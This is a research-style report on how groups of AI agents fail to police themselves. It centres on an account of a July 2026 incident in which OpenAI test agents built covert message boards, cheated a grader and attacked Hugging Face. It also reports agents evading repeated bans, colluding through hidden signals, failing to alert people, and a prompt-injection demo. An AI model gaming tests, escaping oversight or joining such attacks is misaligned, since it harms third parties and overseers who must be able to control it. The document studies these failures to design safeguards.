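Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their original task.

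This is the best evidence that agents can correct themselves without an outside authority, but some of the Mythos 5 truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then relented, so the 98% includes runs in which force ended the fighting first. The agents also had nothing to gain from the conflict. Each was following a legitimate instruction, and they could clear up the misunderstanding by explaining their goals. Explaining would not stop collusion among sellers, who already understand one another.

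The agents in the experiment also had the power to stop one another, but no procedure for deciding who should use it. Any agent with full access to the shared machine could lock out the rest, whether or not it had attacked first. One Mythos Preview agent considered doing so while noting that this could harm "real colleagues". A malicious agent in such a group would have the same power as the others and would probably be less reluctant to use it.

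Groups don't always restrain their members, even when everybody shares a goal. In simulations of a consultancy and a software team, Anthropic found that groups of agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. Anderson describes a real incident in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

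### Warnings that agents give and ignore

Two more of Anthropic's experiments help explain why a warning may fail. In one, an agent used reports from four sources to choose between options, such as two routes, and one of the sources sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could notice when the reports conflicted. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

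The other experiment tested whether a group would listen to a member who knew something the rest didn't. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private information, and these pieces together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always correct. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the right option in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. An agent that is the only one to have seen a fraud is in much the same position, because it has to speak up and then persuade a group that has good reason to believe otherwise.

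Emergence AI tested warnings during staged attacks. According to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, the company builds AI agents and orchestration systems for businesses. Its chief executive argues that agents need an additional safety layer based on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system stays within its rules. The company may therefore benefit commercially from findings that agents fail without better safeguards.

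The company's June paper, *Emergence World* (2026), explains that its platform records every observable event and can stage attacks to see how a population detects and recovers from them. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company released results from eight simulations. Press accounts differ on some details, and *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) counts seven simulated worlds.

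The fullest account, by Inc. Russia, describes eight towns of ten agents each. Seven ran on a single model and the eighth on a mixture. One town died out early, and the other seven faced a phishing attack, with messages designed to make agents open a malicious page or follow hidden instructions. In all seven, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. Some agents still engaged with the malicious material, and a few saved it to their long-term memory as useful technical information. One tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended.

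The researchers later sent every town a forged memo claiming that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems. No town checked the claim before acting on it. In the town running DeepSeek's model, some agents published a refutation within three hours, but the false claim kept circulating.

These agents could also vote, which made bad information more dangerous. Barkley reports that in one scenario agents accepted a false claim without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The town could make a binding decision and carry it out, but nobody had reliably established the facts.

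In the town running Claude, the agents decided together to contact people outside the simulation. According to Inc. Russia, they kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions, and stopped only when the researchers blocked the means of contact. A prohibition without a penalty also had little effect in the *Institutional AI* market experiment.

### Which harms a warning can stop

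Warnings are most useful when an offender needs its victims' cooperation. A scammer earns nothing from an agent that refuses to pay, which is probably why warnings from ordinary agents worked so well in the financial scam simulation by Ren and colleagues.

They can also make a sanction more effective. If a share *w* of buyers heed a warning and refuse to deal with a fraudulent seller, the average gain from an attempted fraud falls from *g* to (1 − *w*)*g*. The deterrence condition then becomes

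*pS* > (1 − *w*)*g*.

In the original marketplace example, the stake had to exceed 50. If half the buyers act on warnings and the chance of detection stays the same, it only has to exceed 25. Honest sellers would then have to lock up less money.

Without a sanction, though, the seller loses nothing by trying again with buyers who ignored the warnings. Warnings are even less effective against an agent that doesn't need anyone's consent. A hacker can break into a server after every other agent has objected, and colluding sellers can keep prices high even if every customer knows about the agreement, as long as there is nowhere else to buy. Stopping them requires someone with the authority to judge the accusation and the power to cut off access. Ye and Steinhardt's peer reports had a verifier to judge them and a platform that could cut off access. A marketplace could likewise treat voluntary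 warnings as a reason to open a case.

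## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the models built on it

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They organised it on a message board that all of them could read, so any agent could have objected, warned the others or looked for a way to alert a person. A few objected, but none alerted a person.

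Two reports on the attack appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the company's systems and its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

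### How isolated agents became a group

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. About 95% of the agents involved used this model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

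The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the program could not be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. All the agents downloaded software from the same internal store, and some noticed that they could create folders there and use the folder names as messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the store to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

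Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden code for any task. They hesitated to submit a code because ExploitGym's published description had led them to expect a grader that would check how they got it. Agents that had already seen their code called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the grader would disqualify them.

Most of the attackers hoped to find information about this grader on Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found this motive in 97 of them. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code.

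Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read private files on a Hugging Face server, and another posted a working copy of the method. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

### Agents that objected

By then the group had its own rules, which let agents claim a task, put a "HOLD" on shared equipment or veto another agent's plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. The rules mainly served to stop agents from interfering with one another, and they did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived.

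A veto did prevent one harmful act. An agent that had gained access to somebody else's email credentials considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset, and it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that cast the veto probably joined the attack.

Only one agent is reported to have refused to take part at all, after recognising the activity as malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

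A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them tried. Some thought it was not their job or saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board. For example, one agent found a private key in a log and asked the board for urgent containment, although the other agents there were probably responsible for the leak.

The search may have missed some objections. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. But even if it missed nine objectors for every one it found, objectors would still have been a small minority.

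### Who stopped the attack

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack began.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using a board, but they let it continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the software store, and OpenAI replaces it, which erases the board |
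| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents build a new board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face spreads to most of the board |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack and stop the tests |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

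Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signs. OpenAI says the leaders of its response did not understand the significance of the messages in early July. Fortune (2026) describes a more deliberate attempt to stop the messaging. OpenAI revoked the agents' ability to post, but the agents then built another board out of folder names.

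Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems about two days after it began. OpenAI contained its agents nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the June alert.

The simultaneous stop on 12 July probably helped too. It removed the most important coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, though partly because the agents had found nothing useful about the grader. But by the next day another agent was coordinating the remaining agents, and they gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store.

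The answers to the report's five questions are mostly discouraging. The agents' instructions allowed only one way of getting the code, and everyone on the board could see the others breaking that rule. But the group never made attacking outsiders an offence, and nobody in it had the job of deciding whether to stop. Hugging Face and OpenAI are the only parties known to have cut agents off.

Removing the attackers also did not stop other agents from reusing their work, and a ban on the attackers would not have either. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

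### An epidemic of unsafe plans

The attackers did not all have to think of the attack themselves. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of failure to an epidemic. The failure starts with an "accidental mutation", when an agent on a legitimate task comes up with an unsafe plan. It spreads by contagion when another agent receives the plan and acts on it. Self-correction happens when an affected agent recognises the problem and stops.

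A large population makes the first step likely even if each agent is quite safe. If each of 10,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of coming up with a harmful plan, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. What happens next depends on the other two processes.

The usual threshold for an epidemic applies here in a simple form. Suppose an affected agent reaches *c* others an hour, each of them adopts the plan with probability *q*, and the agent stays active for *T* hours before it corrects itself or somebody isolates it. The average number of agents it converts is

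*R* = *c* × *q* × *T*.

The behaviour can keep spreading if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. The two invented examples in the table differ only in how many agents each one can reach.

| | Private messages | Shared board |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached per hour (*c*) | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that each adopts the plan (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hours before recovery or isolation (*T*) | 2 | 2 |
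| Agents converted (*R*) | 0.8 | 4 |

With private messages, the first agent converts 0.8 others on average, they convert 0.64 more, and so on. The total comes to four extra agents before the behaviour dies out. With a shared board, one agent converts four, they convert 16, and after four rounds 340 agents have joined the first. (The growth slows once few unaffected agents are left.)

Any one of three changes would bring the second example below the threshold: isolating affected agents in under 30 minutes on average, limiting each agent to fewer than 2.5 contacts an hour, or training agents so that fewer than 5% adopt the plan. Making the first mutation rarer would delay an outbreak without changing *R*.

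A board also weakens isolation because a removed agent's posts can stay up and convert others. The formula doesn't show this explicitly, but *T* has to include the time the posts stay up. The keys that agents found on 19 July are a real example.

### Testing the parts of an epidemic

Wu and colleagues tested whether two ingredients of an epidemic exist, a path between agents and a willingness to continue another agent's unsafe work.

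For the first, Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of running agent tests, drawn from 15 public code repositories. In one popular set-up, each agent works in its own container, a closed-off workspace on a computer, but the containers share a network by default. The researchers sent three new markers from one container to another, and all three arrived. Cutting the receiver's network connection blocked the transfer, as did another set-up that gives each test a separate network. The experiment involved no agents, so it shows that the path exists but not that agents would find it.

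The second experiment used RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 scenarios. The researchers used a modified language model to write the beginning of an unsafe task, inserted it into another agent's history as work already under way, and told the agent to continue. They counted only new prohibited actions that the agent carried out.

Across four model set-ups, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks with an inserted history. The rate of harm was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher with the inserted history than when agents were asked directly for the same harmful result. An agent's refusal of a harmful request is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse to continue harmful work.

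Adoption from a board could be much lower than these rates, because an agent probably treats its own apparent history differently from a stranger's message. If the rates did carry over, an outbreak would be very easy. At 40%, an affected agent that passed its work to three others before being stopped would affect 1.2 of them on average, which is enough for the behavior to spread. At 95%, passing it to two would be more than enough. The normal-task figures are also imprecise. If each scenario ran once, zero harm in 20 tasks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

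Wu and colleagues say they did not observe an unsafe plan spreading from agent to agent on its own. They also mention other explanations for how agents converge on a board, including shared inputs and independent discovery.

### How well the epidemic fits the attack

The attackers rarely corrected themselves, which fits the account well. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) counts 684 attackers, of which only 28 (about 4%) stopped attacking while they were still running. The rest continued until their run ended or somebody cut off their access.

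A rare accidental start fits this case less well. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving one another messages since May, and OpenAI trained the research model while a board for such messages was available. In the July tests, agents started a different board about five hours before the main one. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The agents may therefore have shared a learned habit, which would make this partly a correlated failure. Isolating the first agent to act on that habit would not help much, because others with the same training could soon do the same.

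### A threshold for attacking

Graber explains the rush to join without contagion, using a mean field game. This is a mathematical model of many similar individuals who respond to the overall state of the group rather than to particular members. For example, drivers may choose a route based on how heavy the traffic is, regardless of which cars are in it.

In Graber's model, each agent decides whether and when to attack based on how likely the grader is to check where the agent's answer came from, how much an attack could help change the record the grader would read, and how dangerous the attack seems. If the grader does not check, the agent has no reason to attack because it can submit the code.

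Let *π* be the agents' confidence that the check exists, *η* the danger they see in attacking, *ψ* the power of one attacker to change the record, and *C* the extra power that comes from the group. (Graber writes *C* as a product that grows with the peak number of agents.) No agent attacks unless

*π* > *η*/(*η* + *ψ* + *C*).

Below this threshold, the only equilibrium is one with no attack. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent would do better by changing its own decision. The result holds no matter how quickly the agents make discoveries, how exposed they are to detection or how much they care about the group.

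We can use the formula to compare a larger penalty with a weaker group. Suppose *η* = 2, *ψ* = 1 and *C* = 5, which are again invented numbers.

| Change | Belief needed before any agent attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Agents see twice as much danger | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| The group adds nothing to one agent's power | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Nobody can change the record | 2/2 = 1 |

Danger alone would give the same protection as removing the group's power only if *η* rose from 2 to 12. If the agents were 90% sure that the check existed, *η* would have to reach 54.

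The attack also disappears if agents are certain that nobody will check their work, because *π* is then zero, but this would be a poor safeguard since they could cheat freely. Putting the record out of reach looks better, because it raises the threshold to 1, which no level of confidence can exceed.

However, the agents have to recognise that they cannot change the record. In the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents never managed to erase past entries from their real transcripts, but they kept looking for ways to do it. The guarantee also depends more on the agents' character than it first appears to. An agent that sees no danger in attacking has *η* = 0, so its threshold is zero as long as it thinks it could change the record.

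### Where the model failed

The first version of Graber's model did not match the data, in which a stable minority of agents attacked for about 30 hours before most of the board joined within a day. To explain this, Graber let agents differ in how strongly they believed in the check and added a series of public discoveries. Each discovery lowered the level of belief at which attacking was worthwhile.

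The improved model still cannot explain when the discoveries happened. About a dozen agents made them, roughly a hundred tested and packaged them, and about 700 used the results. A model that treats agents as interchangeable can describe the agents that used the results but not the few that made the discoveries. The obvious extension is to model a few influential agents acting on a large crowd, which Graber leaves to future research.

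In the first version of Graber's model of the 11 July rush, additional attackers make waiting more attractive, because they are likely to find a solution that everyone can use. This is the opposite of a bank run, which the rush resembles, where each withdrawal gives others a reason to withdraw. In the final version, the agents respond separately to the same public news and do not affect one another.

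This conflicts with the epidemic account, in which agents convert one another and removing an active attacker protects those it would have reached. If the agents all respond to the same news instead, removing one of the 700 doesn't affect the others, and the priority in stopping an attack is to take down the news.

Of the 100 agents in the busiest hour, 25 acted on an assignment from another agent and 21 wanted to help their peers, which suggests some direct influence. But nearly all of them also wanted information about the grader, so the evidence on motives does not settle whether direct influence explains the attack. Graber proposes comparing agents that arrived at the same hour with similar resources. If those with assignments from a coordinator attacked earlier or more often than the others, particular agents must have influenced them. The published data do not include the assignments,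 so nobody outside OpenAI and the investigation can run this test yet.

### Why deleting one message often fails

If harmful news drives the group, a monitor could delete it, but *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) shows why this can be harder than it sounds.

Suppose three agents separately tell a fourth that it can safely switch off an audit log, and any one of their messages would be enough to persuade it. Deleting any one message changes nothing because the other two remain. Each message therefore looks harmless if they are tested by deleting one at a time, although together they cause the violation.

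Chidichimo measures this with two quantities. Both are based on *h*, which is how strongly the agent favours the action, calculated from the probabilities its language model assigns to that action and to an alternative. A message's necessity is how much *h* falls when the message is removed from the full conversation. Its sufficiency is how much *h* rises when it is the only message present. In the example, each message has zero necessity and high sufficiency.

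Other violations depend on a combination of messages. For example, an agent might switch off the log only if one message says it is slowing the system down and another says company rules allow agents to switch it off. Deleting either message would then prevent the violation. Chidichimo's method tests combinations of messages to find the smallest deletion that works.

In the main experiment, conversations of 10 to 50 messages included planted messages that supported a prohibited action. Across 1,670 qualifying cases, deleting the messages the method selected cut violations from 93% to 6%. Deleting only the most necessary message left violations at 45%. The difference was largest when several messages had the same content.

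| Planted messages | Violations after deleting the most necessary one | Violations after deleting the selected group |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each sufficient alone | 81% | 7% |
| Three, each sufficient alone | 99% | 10% |

The same pattern appeared when agents wrote their own messages. In one task, agents discussed a software release under a rule that audit logging must stay on. They switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions, most often when they had an incentive to. Of the 485 violations that Chidichimo could analyse, 61% had redundant support, meaning that any one of several messages was enough to produce the violation. Removing the selected messages lowered violations in the 485 cases from 98% to 9% and raised the share of correct decisions about the release from 20% to 79%. In a second task, where agents handled requests that needed identity checks, none of 1,800 decisions broke the rules.

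Deletion can also do damage. Chidichimo applied the method to recorded games of Among Us, in which players try to identify hidden impostors and vote them out. When an agent had wrongly voted against an innocent player, deleting the supporting information cut repeat votes against that player from 89% to 39%, but 63% of the new votes still went against an innocent player, often a different one. When the original vote had been correct, deletion cut repeat votes from 92% to 54%. The method can find the information that supports a decision, but someone else has to judge whether the decision is wrong.

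The method would also be difficult to use on a board like the one in July, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files. The longest conversations in the main experiment had 50 messages, and the method became less effective as conversations grew longer. The monitor also has to know which action to prevent, and needs access to the agent's model or a good substitute for it.

Redundancy creates a problem for sanctions as well as for deletion. Excluding one of the three agents in the audit-log example would be no more useful than deleting one message. A rule that punishes agents only if their contribution was necessary would punish none of the three. A rule that punishes every agent whose message was sufficient would punish all three, but might also punish an honest agent that repeated what it had heard.

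### What can be learned from one attack

The attack is strong evidence that agents can watch harm happen and fail to stop it, but much weaker evidence about whether sanctions work, because nobody tried any. The agents had no deposits to lose, no vote on who should leave and no official way to report one another. A similar population with those tools might have behaved better.

The attacking agents were also an unusual population. Nearly all ran on one research model trained for persistence and teamwork, and many faced tasks they could not solve honestly. Their tests involved breaking into software, with normal safeguards switched off. Agents from several companies doing office work would differ in all these respects.

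The attack became public because it succeeded. If other groups of agents came up with a bad plan and dropped it, there would probably be no report, so this case cannot show how often groups correct themselves. Wu and colleagues mention another improvised board, a public wiki where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems wrote about 18,000 posts, exchanging answers and ways around restrictions. This suggests that shared channels are a recurring problem, but it does not show that they usually lead to attacks.

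The attack does not independently confirm the models, because Graber revised the mean field game to fit the attack, and Wu and colleagues designed their account with it in mind. Graber claims only that the approach is feasible. The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Chidichimo do provide separate evidence about parts of the process.

### Speed, shared channels and the size of the penalty

Despite those limits, the evidence gives reason to doubt that larger penalties would have helped much. The agents already expected the grader to disqualify them for obtaining the code improperly, and that expectation led many of them to attack in search of a way around the check.

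It also made some agents easier to recruit. Agents on the board ran risky experiments that could ruin their chance of passing, and recruiters looked for volunteers that were already poisoned. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose because its score was already worthless. Slashing an agent's whole stake for a first offence could have the same effect, unless the agent can earn its way back or is removed immediately.

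Peer reports and votes would probably have failed too. Over 90% of the long-standing members joined the attack, so a majority vote would have favoured the attackers. Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms can work even when most agents are bad, if the verifier is honest, but somebody has to file a report first. An official reporting channel might have persuaded the few agents that considered alerting someone to file one.

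Exclusion looks more promising if it is fast and covers many agents at once. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in a store meant for software packages. A circuit breaker that paused the tests when it detected this traffic would have acted about two days before the attack. It could have worked without analyzing the content of the messages. Pausing the tests would also have interrupted honest agents, but this would have done little harm because OpenAI could run the tests again.

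The events of 6 to 8 July showed that restarting the same agents with a clean store would not have been enough, because the agents found a new way to communicate within about two days and later used several others. A lasting fix has to separate agents by default and allow only the connections their work requires. If agents need a shared board, its owner could make posts expire, and could remove every copy of a harmful post along with the agents that acted on it.

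These measures belong to whoever controls the agents' environment. Hugging Face did not control it, so it could only defend its own systems.

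## Which threats these mechanisms cannot reach

The mechanisms described so far differ most in who decides whether an offence has taken place.

| Case | What counted as an offence | Who could see it | Who decided | What was meant to stop it | Could the offender return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's proposed market | Malicious or negligent conduct | Monitoring software | An AI overseer | Loss of bond, revoked credentials | Only by hiding its owner |
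| Ethereum | Signing conflicting messages | Anyone holding both messages | A fixed rule | Loss of stake, forced exit | Yes, with a new key and deposit |
| Steem | Nothing defined | Everyone | Whoever held 17 seats | Freezes and confiscation | Yes, Sun's side lifted the freeze |
| Two-firm market with fines | Dividing the market | A monitoring program | Programs with fixed rules | Fines, short suspensions | Yes, by design |
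| Peer-report simulations | Breaking platform rules | Other agents, to varying degrees | A small language model | Removal | Not during the run |
| Bans in simulated social networks | False news and fraud | A language-model detector | The same detector | A ban | Not tested |
| Moltbook | Nothing agreed | Every reader | Nobody | Replies and downvotes | It never had to leave |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Getting the code by a forbidden route | Every agent on the board | Nobody on the board | Lockout and shutdown by two companies | Other agents reused its keys |

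Ethereum comes closest to a population that corrects itself. Its members supply the evidence and all run the rule that applies the penalty, but that rule covers only acts that leave signed proof. In the simulations, a program or language model outside the population gave the verdict.

Correction requires detecting harm, deciding how to respond, acting, and keeping harmful agents from returning. Each threat below defeats at least one of these four steps, however well the others work.

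### Harm with no offence or no single offender

Suppose a few insurers sell through one marketplace, and thousands of shopping agents look for the cheapest policy. When one insurer cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. The insurer raises its price to cope with the rush, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. Reid and colleagues use a similar example to show how agents can destabilise a market by responding to the same signal. They cite the 2010 Flash Crash, when algorithmic trading helped to briefly wipe roughly $1 trillion off US shares.

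Correction fails at the deciding step here. Every agent did what its owner wanted and no rule forbade it, so a verifier would find no violation.

In other cases something clearly goes wrong, but no single agent is responsible. The non-profit Sage runs the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, even though people kept telling them it wasn't real. The Village banned o3 after months of similar inventions, but o3 could not have caused this failure alone.

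Better logs help when investigators lack records or can't find the decisive step, but not when no step was decisive. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation", and only the whole group can be held responsible for the result.

The best responses to these threats don't require a judgment against any agent. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its purchase would give the insurers time to adjust, and a circuit breaker could pause switching when too many agents move at once. Quotas can also protect a shared resource. Members could vote for such rules, but somebody has to measure the total and enforce the limit. Voluntary restraint works poorly because agents that hold back lose out to those that don't. Owners can also agree in advance who will be responsible for a joint failure, though such a contract is between people and doesn't count as correction by agents.

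### Coordination that leaves no evidence

Agents in the simulated markets colluded without exchanging messages, and something similar seems to happen in real markets. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no channel for communicating, but each could learn from its rivals' responses that price cuts weren't profitable.

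Agents can hide messages to each other in their choice of words or in the size or timing of a bid. They may also drift into a shorthand that people can't read, simply because it is more efficient. Punishing agents for the conversations that people can read may make matters worse, because it rewards them for finding a less visible way to coordinate.

When agents collude to keep prices high, detection fails and peer reports are unlikely to help. The agents' owners also profit, so they have little reason to investigate. Customers can see that prices are high but not why.

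A monitor can still look for the effects of an agreement, as the Oracle did in the two-firm market. A platform can also make agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing freely, which leaves fewer places to hide a signal. Both controls require a central authority that can impose them.

### Three tiers, and where a monitor can stand

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The thirty colluding sellers from the earlier marketplace would face very different monitoring in each tier.

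Under **singular governance**, one organisation runs every agent. If one company ran the marketplace and all thirty sellers, its staff could read every log, compare the accounts and switch all the sellers off. Nobody could stop them from looking for the pattern, though they might miss it.

Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept shared rules. Each seller's owner can inspect only its own agent. But the marketplace operator sits between the agents, so it can see all sales and reviews and suspend accounts. The rules can also require owners to share logs and report incidents.

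In **open environments**, agents deal with one another over public infrastructure that no single party governs. The sellers might find customers through a dozen directories and receive money through several payment systems. Each service would see only a few sales, so none could tell that all thirty sellers were praising one another. Even someone who worked out the pattern would have no authority to demand more records or close the accounts.

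The monitoring that works under federated governance therefore doesn't carry over to open environments. Reid and colleagues point out that an open environment has neither a platform between the participants nor an operator to maintain the monitoring. Circuit breakers have the same problem, because a failure can spread through several registries and marketplaces, and no single operator can halt them all. It is also unclear who would be legally responsible for the interruption if an operator tried.

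Organisations could pool their data voluntarily, which would be a truly distributed mechanism. But the methods are at an early stage, and colluders can decline to take part. Agents also lack a shared identity system. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents in the way that Let's Encrypt issues certificates to websites.

A company can also enter an open environment by accident. An agent built to serve human customers may end up dealing with the customers' own agents, whose behaviour nobody has tested. In a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a hidden instruction made an agent set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram, which its owner was not monitoring.

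For now, the most dependable protection in an open environment is to give an agent few tools and a narrow job, and to treat every other agent as untrusted. This agent-level safety protects the company that uses it but leaves the harmful agents free to look for other victims.

### Harm done before anyone decides

A correct verdict comes too late if the harm is already done. The natural response is to delay irreversible acts, and a simple calculation shows how long the delay must be.

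Suppose the market holds every large order for *D* hours before it becomes final, and reviewers take *m* hours on average to find and cancel a harmful one. If the review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are quick and a few take very long, the share of harmful orders cancelled in time is

1 − e^(−*D*/*m*).

If review takes six hours on average, a one-hour delay stops only 15% of harmful orders, while a 24-hour delay stops 98%. Honest buyers would also have to wait 24 hours, so a market would probably apply the longer delay only to large or unusual orders.

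Delays also give people time to correct mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel before the supplier ships anything.

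A distributed mechanism can include a delay, such as Ethereum's withdrawal delay, which every validator's software applies. But a delay only works on actions that pass through a channel with such a rule. It doesn't stop hackers, whose attacks bypass those channels, and it can't undo a disclosure once another company has read the data.

### Gains larger than any stake

The deterrence condition requires a stake larger than *g*/*p*, the gain divided by the chance of detection. If *g* has no clear limit, as when a government wants to disable a rival's payment system, even the largest available penalty is too small, so correction fails at the acting step.

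An agent that plans to exploit its good reputation, a tactic Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal", can also wait until the prize is large enough.

Limiting what an owner can gain from fraud is easier than repeatedly raising the stake. Suppose a marketplace limits each owner to 100 in unfinished deals, and one fraud in five is detected. A stake above 500 then deters a single large fraud, however much money passes through the marketplace. The limit has to apply to each owner, not each agent, because otherwise an owner with thirty agents could take 3,000. Larger deals would need a person's approval. A smart contract can enforce the limit without a central operator, but someone still has to establish who owns which agents.

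Making owners liable for damage goes further than slashing, because a court can take assets that were never deposited. An injured party may bring the claim, but a court has to decide it, so liability is not a distributed mechanism. It is also weak against an owner that is bankrupt, anonymous or a hostile state. Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent has no accountable owner, either because somebody set it up that way or because it outlived its owner. They leave open how existing law applies to agents' conduct.

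### Judges with a shared blind spot

The usual response to an unreliable verifier is to add more verifiers and take a majority vote. If 101 verifiers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given case is about one in 10²⁴.

Now suppose all the judges share a blind spot that arises in 5% of cases. To be right 90% of the time overall, each judge must be right in about 94.7% of the other cases, where their mistakes are still independent. The table gives the share of cases that the majority gets wrong.

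| Number of judges | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spot in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |
| 101 | About one case in 10²⁴ | 5.0% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few judges, and no number of extra judges brings the error below 5%.

The 5% is an average over ordinary cases. An agent that discovers the blind spot can choose only offences that fall into it, and the majority would then be wrong about that agent every time.

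Language models seem to share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected in the whole set. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

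Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent judges. With *k* = 9 and *r* = 0.391, this comes to 9/4.128, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%.

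People disagreed to a medium or high degree on two thirds of the pairs, so some of the models' "mistakes" may have been reasonable readings. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different task where they chose the better of two responses.

Studies of other tasks point the same way:

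- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.
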